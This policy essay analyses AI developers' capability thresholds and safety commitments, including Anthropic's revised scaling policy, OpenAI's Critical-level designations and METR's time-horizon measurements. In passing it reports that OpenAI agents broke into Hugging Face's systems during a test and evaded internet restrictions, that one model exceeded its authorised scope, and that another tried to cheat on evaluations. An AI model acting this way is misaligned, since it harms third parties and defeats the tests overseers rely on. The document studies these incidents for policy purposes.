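Suppose, with invented numbers, that after testing, a company estimates a 10 to 30 percent chance that its model is dangerous. If a safeguard costs 1 and would prevent harm of 20 if the model is dangerous, the company should adopt it whenever the chance exceeds 5 percent, so it doesn't need a better test. If a stronger safeguard costs 10, the chance has to exceed 50 percent, and the test results don't justify adopting it. If competitors offer an equally dangerous model without protection, the first safeguard might prevent harm of only 2, and would then also require a chance above 50 percent.

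This is roughly what happened to Anthropic's policy. The company put the ASL-3 safeguards in place at a cost it considered reasonable, but expected those for later levels to be far more expensive and perhaps impossible for it to build alone.

OpenAI has also acted before confirming that a model had reached a threshold. In July 2025, it treated its ChatGPT Agent as High in biology and chemistry without definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm. On 7 August 2026, according to Reuters, it said it "cannot rule out" that an unreleased model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stronger controls. On 1 September, OpenAI designated Astra its first model at that level, and two days later it began releasing the model to selected customers.

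Under OpenAI's 2023 rules, the company scored the risk that remained after safeguards and could not further develop a model that still scored above "high". In the 2025 version, the level describes what a model can do, and OpenAI may release a model rated Critical if its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. The public version of Astra refuses advanced hacking requests, and Axios reported that OpenAI would limit the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. The hardest judgement was therefore whether those safeguards were sufficient, for which the framework sets no numerical threshold.

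### Version 3.0 and the end of the pause commitment

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic gave three reasons for rewriting the policy: the zone of ambiguity, a political climate that favoured competitiveness over regulation, and some later requirements that one company couldn't meet alone. For example, the research organisation RAND had described its highest security level, meant to stop top-priority operations by the most capable states, as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have written definitions of ASL-4 and ASL-5 that were easy to meet, but thought that would defeat the purpose of the policy.

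Anthropic separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it can't commit to unilaterally. For AI that can automate research, it recommends security roughly at RAND's fourth level, which is designed to stop theft by states. In its own plan, Anthropic promises ambitious security research, comprehensive records of internal AI development, and tests of its models' behaviour.

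Anthropic had always allowed itself exceptions to its commitments. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, published by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund describe how these broadened. In 2023, the company could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. From 2024, it could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. It would then have had to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

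Version 3.0 reversed the starting point. Anthropic used to begin with strong safeguards, which it could lower if competitors lagged behind. It now begins with weaker ones and promises to delay development if necessary in two situations:

- it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match its highly capable model, in which case it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained or no longer has a significant lead;
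- it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk, in which case it will delay until it matches them.

The reversal matters most when Anthropic doesn't know what its competitors are doing, which it says will often be the case. The old policy kept the strong safeguards in place in that situation, but neither of the new policy's promises to delay applies.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of Anthropic's policy, argued in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he had always expected if-then commitments to work mainly by shaping regulation. He said his earlier writing had generally discussed escape clauses. He also feared that a company could do harm by going too far without political support. Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to announce that it had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger expensive safeguards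 or a pause.

They first reacted badly to the new version, then warmed to it. They think Anthropic had three options: keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and use the escape clause, or drop it openly. They prefer the third, and they value the Risk Reports because these also cover powerful models that Anthropic uses only internally. They worried most that, without the pause commitment, Anthropic would be more likely to deploy models that pose unacceptable risks. They argue that disclosing such risks in a report won't alarm the public as much as a pause would. They also fear that other companies will weaken their policies without adding the new reports, and they note that Anthropic will mostly be assessing itself.

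Mowshowitz agrees that dropping the promise openly was better than breaking it quietly, but he objects that people had relied on it. In an exchange he quotes, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic told a critic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear". Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Habryka considers the old policy unworkable, but thinks Anthropic should answer for a promise that helped it win acceptance.

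Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who supports the new version, concedes much of this, writing that the company and many of its staff had made the commitments sound far more ironclad than they were, and that this deserved criticism. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, denied that the company had made a U-turn and said that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

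The written escape clause supports Anthropic, but its staff have made statements that support its critics. Mowshowitz proposes saying that Anthropic is "intending" to do things, not that it is "committed" to them. That seems accurate for the company's published goals, but it goes too far for the promises to delay, which remain conditional commitments even though Anthropic can change them too.

Chris Painter of METR raised a different concern, that without a definite threshold, danger might grow slowly and no single moment would set off an alarm. Risk Reports address this only in part. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, but acknowledged that the relevant abilities might change suddenly as models grew. It also had Claude, its own AI, review the assessment.

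### A threshold that Anthropic crossed by forecast

Before version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic had a threshold for a model that could do the whole job of a junior remote researcher at the company. On 10 February 2026, it said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed the threshold, along with the requirement that Anthropic make an affirmative case that it had dealt with the risks of a model pursuing its own goals.

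The timing looks bad, since Anthropic removed a threshold that it might soon have crossed. But Thomas says staff had been discussing something like version 3.0 since January 2025. Anthropic had also published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, even though it judged that the model hadn't crossed the threshold.

Anthropic kept a higher threshold, meant to capture the start of rapid self-improvement. It would be met if AI replaced all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to five times their cost. It would also be met if Anthropic were to "observe or expect" AI progress at twice the earlier rate, plausibly because of automation.

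Doubling the rate of AI progress is harder than it sounds because yearly gains multiply. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold gain. Doubling that rate means fitting two years' progress into one, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). If computing power still only triples, algorithms have to become 27 times as efficient, which is three years' normal algorithmic progress in one. Doubling researchers' productivity would probably fall well short of that.

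In July 2026, Anthropic added that steady progress wouldn't count, even if AI was responsible for it. Suppose progress would have slowed to a threefold gain a year without AI tools, but the tools kept it at ninefold. The tools would have doubled the rate, but progress would be no faster than before. Anthropic reasoned that the trend might then continue without speeding up.

Four months later, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. Playtech.ro's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură* (2026) traces the change through documents that Anthropic filed with the SEC before selling shares to the public. On 2 November, it said it might soon meet the threshold, and on 10 November it said it had. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes Anthropic's explanation that it based the decision on "what we expect from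 future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current ones. A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably hadn't met the threshold.

As Zinner points out, both statements can be true, because the threshold covers expected progress as well as observed progress. A forecast can therefore meet it, as with the Federal Reserve's condition on projected inflation. This lets Anthropic act before the acceleration starts, but outsiders can't check a company's expectations as they can check a test score. Anthropic had some reason to stay silent just before a share sale, which makes the announcement more credible, but it also had a legal reason to warn investors about a serious risk.

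Crossing the threshold required Anthropic to do the security research, keep the records and run the tests in its own plan, and to get outside review if it significantly redacts a Risk Report covering such models. It didn't trigger a pause. The promise to delay would apply only if one of the two conditions about competitors was also met, and at least the first would be hard to meet while OpenAI was releasing models of similar strength.

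Some of the planned work has calendar deadlines. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* include a goal, due 1 January 2027, to find jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its public reward programme combined. Anthropic marked it complete on 6 October 2026 after comparing its automated system with reward programmes it ran from April to September. Version 3.0 therefore replaced part of a state-contingent commitment with date-based goals. Outsiders can more easily tell whether Anthropic has missed a date than whether a model has crossed a threshold, but Anthropic itself judges whether it has met each goal.

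### Pauses that no threshold required

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios reported that OpenAI said on 18 August it had paused some training for two weeks and would rewrite its safety rules. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. On 20 September, another agent got around internet restrictions during training. OpenAI then paused training and other tool-using work with its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported. By the end of the month, it had also shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which Reuters reported had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in tests.

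OpenAI said it made these pauses because of what its models had done, whereas its capability levels concern what a model could do. The Hugging Face attack also happened during a test of dangerous abilities, so the test itself caused some of the harm that the threshold was meant to prevent.

Anthropic paused without such an incident. On 30 November, it stopped the general release of new advanced models and postponed early training of its next model from November to January, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). Dario Amodei, its chief executive, described the six-week delay as proactive, not a response to a particular safety risk. The company planned to use the time to move technical staff to safety work and better protect its model weights. Amodei called the delays costly, though Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause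 on the release of its next AI model*, reported that Anthropic's shares jumped on the news.

Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to help develop later ones. This rule needs no capability test, and it slows development proportionally more as the cycle gets shorter. As a hypothetical example, if each model took 60 days to produce its successor, the wait would lengthen the cycle to 74 days and cut the speed by about a fifth. If AI shortened the cycle to 7 days, the wait would lengthen it to 21 and cut the speed by two-thirds. The company could complete at most 26 such cycles a year, however fast AI research became.

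*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues for slowing AI development but not stopping it. Amodei considers a halt infeasible and undesirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He wants legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and outside evaluators working inside companies, limit the speed of self-improvement, and slow the most advanced development. Such a law could also bind Anthropic's competitors, which would answer the company's main objection to pausing alone.

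Zvi Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's best practices are still "woefully inadequate" and that its example also encourages other companies to race. In April 2026, he had promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost. The November pause comes closer to meeting that condition than he seemed to expect, though six weeks is short and Anthropic can end it whenever it chooses.

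## What the earlier thresholds suggest for AI commitments

AI companies' commitments lack several features that made the older commitments work, though the companies can copy some of them. For example, Anthropic can end its November pause whenever it likes, but a reactor operator that has to shut down can't restart until it meets the limit or the NRC changes the limit.

### Test scores and the unemployment rate

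AI companies use test scores much as the Federal Reserve used the unemployment rate, as a stand-in for something nobody can measure directly. The unemployment rate became a less useful guide as the economy neared full employment, and test scores likewise become less useful as a model nears the threshold.

Painter (2025), in *Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments" for Extreme Security*, describes the usual case for a model's safety as an "inability argument". The developer sets harder and harder tasks until the model starts failing, and concludes that it can't yet do anything as hard as the dangerous task. Painter, METR's policy director, warned that this argument was getting harder to make because models might soon master even tasks that take a human researcher a full working day.

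In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) suggests designing the hardest practical test first, which he calls a limit eval. For example, the model might have to guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making a biological weapon. Developers could then use tests that are easier to run and that cover skills the limit eval requires, since a model that fails them would fail the limit eval too. If a model passes the limit eval, Karnofsky thinks the developer should arguably assume a strong possibility that it is dangerous. This approach delays the point at which the tests stop being useful, but doesn't remove it.

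Measures of AI ability can also disagree by more than the labour-market indicators did in 2014. A common measure is METR's time horizon, the longest task a model can complete at a given success rate, usually 50 percent. Task length is the time a skilled person takes. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares benchmark projections with companies' own data at an 80 percent success rate. He finds that models manage real research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after his adjustments, and nine minutes at Google. The projections are 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. Some of the gap comes from how METR defines task length, because it times people who are new to a project, and experts may be much faster.

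The success rate that a threshold requires also matters. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own, up from 23 percent in March. That might be too low for a company that needs reliable work, but an attacker who succeeds half the time and can recognise success has a 94 percent chance of succeeding at least once in four independent attempts. Whoever sets the threshold therefore needs a model of the consequences to choose the success rate.

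Coding scores may be a particularly poor guide to whether AI can automate AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful. The models are stronger on tasks that a computer can mark, which are also the easiest to put in a test.

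### What reactor engineers can test

Reactor limits depend on models of consequences that engineers can partly check by testing materials and counting how often pumps fail. Karnofsky proposed six AI thresholds in 2024 and acknowledged that none yet had an in-depth public analysis of how the harm would happen. He looked for capabilities with a "nontrivial" chance of causing more than $100 billion in damage. If "nontrivial" means 1 percent, the expected damage is above $1 billion, and if it means 10 percent, above $10 billion. The NRC can ask an operator to show that a longer repair adds less than a 1-in-a-million chance of core damage, but nobody could defend a figure like that for an AI model.

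The reactor rules for safety equipment may be easier to copy. Plant staff check that valves are open and pumps work, whatever the chance of an accident. Painter expects developers to rely less on showing that a model is incapable of harm and more on showing that their monitoring and internal controls would contain a capable one. A company can test those controls every week by trying to defeat them. These tests could still miss an attack the testers hadn't thought of, just as the NRC's risk estimate for Davis-Besse missed corrosion.

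### Cheap pauses and readable quantities

American exchanges check the S&P 500 every second and halt trading for 15 minutes if it falls far enough. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates that evaluating one model typically takes at least one to two weeks, partly because reviewers must check whether the model cheated. A developer can reverse a decision to delay a release but can't recall published model weights. Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model in development is probably the nearest equivalent to a trading halt, since it is short and needs no capability test.

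Painter suggests basing some conditions on records of how a company uses AI internally, or on incident reports. Usage is easy to measure. In October, OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of agent time a day at list prices, 62 percent more than in September. At that rate, usage doubles about every six weeks, so a threshold in dollars would go out of date far faster than the Dow's point levels did. Incidents are also easier to observe than abilities, but by the time one is reported, some harm has usually happened, as when the Federal Reserve waited for realised inflation before acting.

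### Capability without severity

WHO's 2009 phases described how far a virus had spread, not how ill it made people. Similarly, a capability threshold describes what a model can do, not how much damage would follow, which depends on other people's defences and on what attackers could already do. In Karnofsky's example, a model becomes very useful for fraud, early incidents lead banks to improve their detection, and much of the potential damage never happens. He leaves capabilities like this out of his proposed thresholds. Painter says companies often ask whether a test shows risk beyond what someone could do with a search engine.

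The vaccine contracts suggest separating actions worth taking at any severity, such as starting production, from those that can wait, such as fixing the quantity. An AI company could start strengthening its security as soon as a model might have crossed a threshold, and decide how widely to release the model once it knows more about the likely harm. Waiting to decide would cost the company some sales if the model turned out to be harmless.

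### The margin for an ability that doubles

When a quantity grows by doubling, the margin is a division, as it was for hospital admissions:

threshold = harm level ÷ 2^((time between assessments + response time) ÷ doubling time)

Suppose that serious harm becomes possible when a model's time horizon reaches 100 hours. That number is invented, and companies generally don't write their thresholds in hours, but METR's time horizons have a published growth rate. Kwa and colleagues (2025), who introduced the measure, found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR (2026) later calculated doubling times of 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. Newsroom America gives a doubling time of four months.

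Anthropic's October 2024 policy allowed six months between rounds of tests. The table shows the growth over that period, the threshold if safeguards are ready at once, and the threshold if they take another three months.

| Doubling time | Growth in six months | Threshold, safeguards ready | Threshold, three months to respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.8 times | 55 hours | 41 hours |
| 4 months | 2.8 times | 35 hours | 21 hours |
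| 89 days | 4.1 times | 24 hours | 12 hours |

Painter says thresholds let people "sidestep" the debate about how fast AI will progress, but here the same harm level leads to a threshold of 12 or 41 hours, depending on the assumed pace of progress. If the company tested every month and had its safeguards ready, the range would narrow to 79–91 hours. Karnofsky's criteria for choosing thresholds also include a forecast, because he wants capabilities that "might emerge relatively soon".

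METR's interval for the 131-day doubling time is 107 to 161 days, which implies 2.2- to 3.3-fold growth in six months. METR gives no interval for the 89-day doubling time, and it published both figures before correcting a modelling mistake in March 2026. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling times changed by less than 10 percent. The choice of years to extrapolate therefore matters much more than the choice of statistical method.

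Recent data may exaggerate how fast AI time horizons are growing. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. METR estimated the time horizon of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, at about 6 minutes, so part of the rapid growth since then may come from passing through this easier range.

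Growth may also have sped up. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's estimate that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, on an index of benchmark scores. METR thinks AI's help with research probably accounts for most of the speed-up. Naam cites a rule of thumb that time horizons double with each five-point rise on a similar index, so twice the pace would halve the doubling time. If it fell from 89 days to about 45, time horizons would grow 17-fold in six months. That is an extreme case, since Naam notes that Anthropic was partly catching up with competitors and that two economists attribute much of the acceleration to higher spending. But it shows a particular difficulty with thresholds for automated AI research, because a model close to the threshold may also shorten the time left before it is crossed.

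Measurement error calls for an even larger margin. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 320 minutes, with an upper bound 2.3 times as high. Allowing for an error of that size would lower the 24-hour threshold to about 10 hours. More frequent testing wouldn't necessarily help, because METR had measured human times for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and it warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

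METR (2026) had even more trouble with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that tried to cheat on some tasks. Its time horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted the cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR didn't consider any of these figures robust. Whether the model crossed a 24-hour threshold would have depended on the scoring rule.

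METR's November update is titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), even though it added much longer tasks.

### One indicator or several

Using several indicators helps only if the commitment specifies how to combine them. Suppose a company has three tests, each with a 30 percent chance of missing a dangerous model and a 10 percent chance of flagging a harmless one, and their errors are independent. If any single test can trigger action, the company misses 3 percent of dangerous models and flags 27 percent of harmless ones. If all three tests must flag a model before the company acts, it flags almost no harmless models but misses 66 percent of dangerous ones. In 2020 the Federal Reserve required both of its conditions to be met before it would raise rates, and it then raised them late.

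Errors in AI tests are probably correlated, because so many of the tests use tasks that a computer can mark. METR's assessment of Anthropic combined benchmark scores with staff surveys and interviews, and these sources are likely to go wrong in different ways. But more indicators also give a company more room to explain one away, as FirstEnergy did with its clogged filters.

### Triggers, decisions and expiry dates

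A trigger suits a cheap safeguard because false alarms do little harm. Karnofsky argues that a company doesn't even need a commitment for a quick, cheap measure and can adopt it as soon as the risk seems plausible.

An expensive action, such as a long pause, gives a company a strong reason to conclude that its model hasn't crossed the threshold. Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 hadn't met the AI research threshold but called that judgement uncertain, Zinner reports. If crossing the threshold had meant an automatic pause, the company would have had more to gain from that judgement. A threshold that only prompts a decision reduces this pressure, but it leaves the company free to decide against acting. The company could limit that freedom by promising to publish its decision, with reasons, within a fixed number of days.

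Review dates don't work if nobody has to act on them, as happened with the exchanges' quarterly reviews after 1988. Reviews also need to be more frequent for AI. If time horizons double every four months, they grow eightfold between annual reviews. The exchanges must now review their rule after any halt or large fall, and a company could review its commitments after a serious incident or a set amount of measured growth.

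Expiry dates are more useful for exceptions to a commitment than for the commitment itself. When the NRC grants a one-time extension, the old limit returns automatically when the extension ends. If an AI company lowered its safeguards because of a competitor, the exception could lapse after three months unless the company justified it again. If the whole commitment expired, the company could drop its safeguards by doing nothing.

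### An approver who can refuse

Unlike the NRC, which can refuse to change a limit, METR can only publish its disagreement. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models it had as of 15 July was low. But METR thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. The review came out on 5 November, 113 days after the date it covered. At an 89-day doubling time, time horizons would have grown by a factor of 2.4 in that time, so a slow approver can use up much of the margin.

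Secrecy is a bigger problem for AI than it was for reactors. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing what sped up Anthropic's AI R&D would help others go faster. That concern is reasonable, but it is a stronger reason for showing the evidence to a regulator in confidence than for letting the company choose who sees it. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) compares outside evaluators with bank examiners and finds the evaluators far less independent, because their access depends on company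 policy.

### Writing the exit in advance

Painter thought it quite likely that companies would feel pressure to break their own limits because a competitor had. He wanted their policies to state what they would then owe the public. A company might have to admit the risk and press for government action, much as Anthropic's 2024 policy required, and be open with its staff. This resembles Lohmann's costly escape clause, because a company harms its own interests when it announces that its industry has become dangerous. The harm may also tempt a company to keep quiet.

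Another option is for tighter rules to take effect at once and looser ones only after, say, three months. Anthropic's narrower security standard of 14 May 2025 would then have started in August, after the company activated ASL-3 on 22 May. Anthropic would have had to protect its model weights against more insiders or delay the model. The drawback is that sound corrections would also have to wait. The Federal Reserve's new wording of March 2014 would have started in June, two months after unemployment fell below 6.5 percent.

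### Limits of the comparison

These cases come from only four fields (central banking, nuclear power, stock markets and public health), and the best-known thresholds in those fields are not a random sample. Failures such as Davis-Besse attract investigators, while thresholds that worked without incident, or that institutions considered and rejected, leave fewer records. The cases can show how a commitment might fail, but not how often such commitments do.

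Public bodies or regulated firms also set the earlier thresholds. The Federal Reserve doesn't lose customers by keeping a promise, and American exchanges halt together. If only one exchange had stopped on 9 March 2020, traders could have kept selling elsewhere. A single AI company that pauses is in much the same position. This is a strong reason not to expect a company to keep an expensive commitment alone, but it matters less for cheap safeguards or for rules that bind every developer.

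The older thresholds also had longer histories behind them. In 1997, officials could count the days since 1945 on which the Dow had fallen as far, whereas METR's updated trend since 2023 is based on 14 models. Even with decades of productivity data, the Bank of England was wrong by more than two years about when its threshold would be crossed. AI companies have less history to draw on, so they will probably need wider margins and more frequent revisions, which will make it harder for outsiders to tell whether a revision corrects an error or weakens the commitment.

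AI models can affect the results of their own tests, a problem that none of the four fields had to the same degree. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, tried to cheat on METR's tasks. The tester's choices also affect results. When METR changed its testing software, two of the five models it compared, GPT-4o and o3, scored significantly lower on the same tasks.
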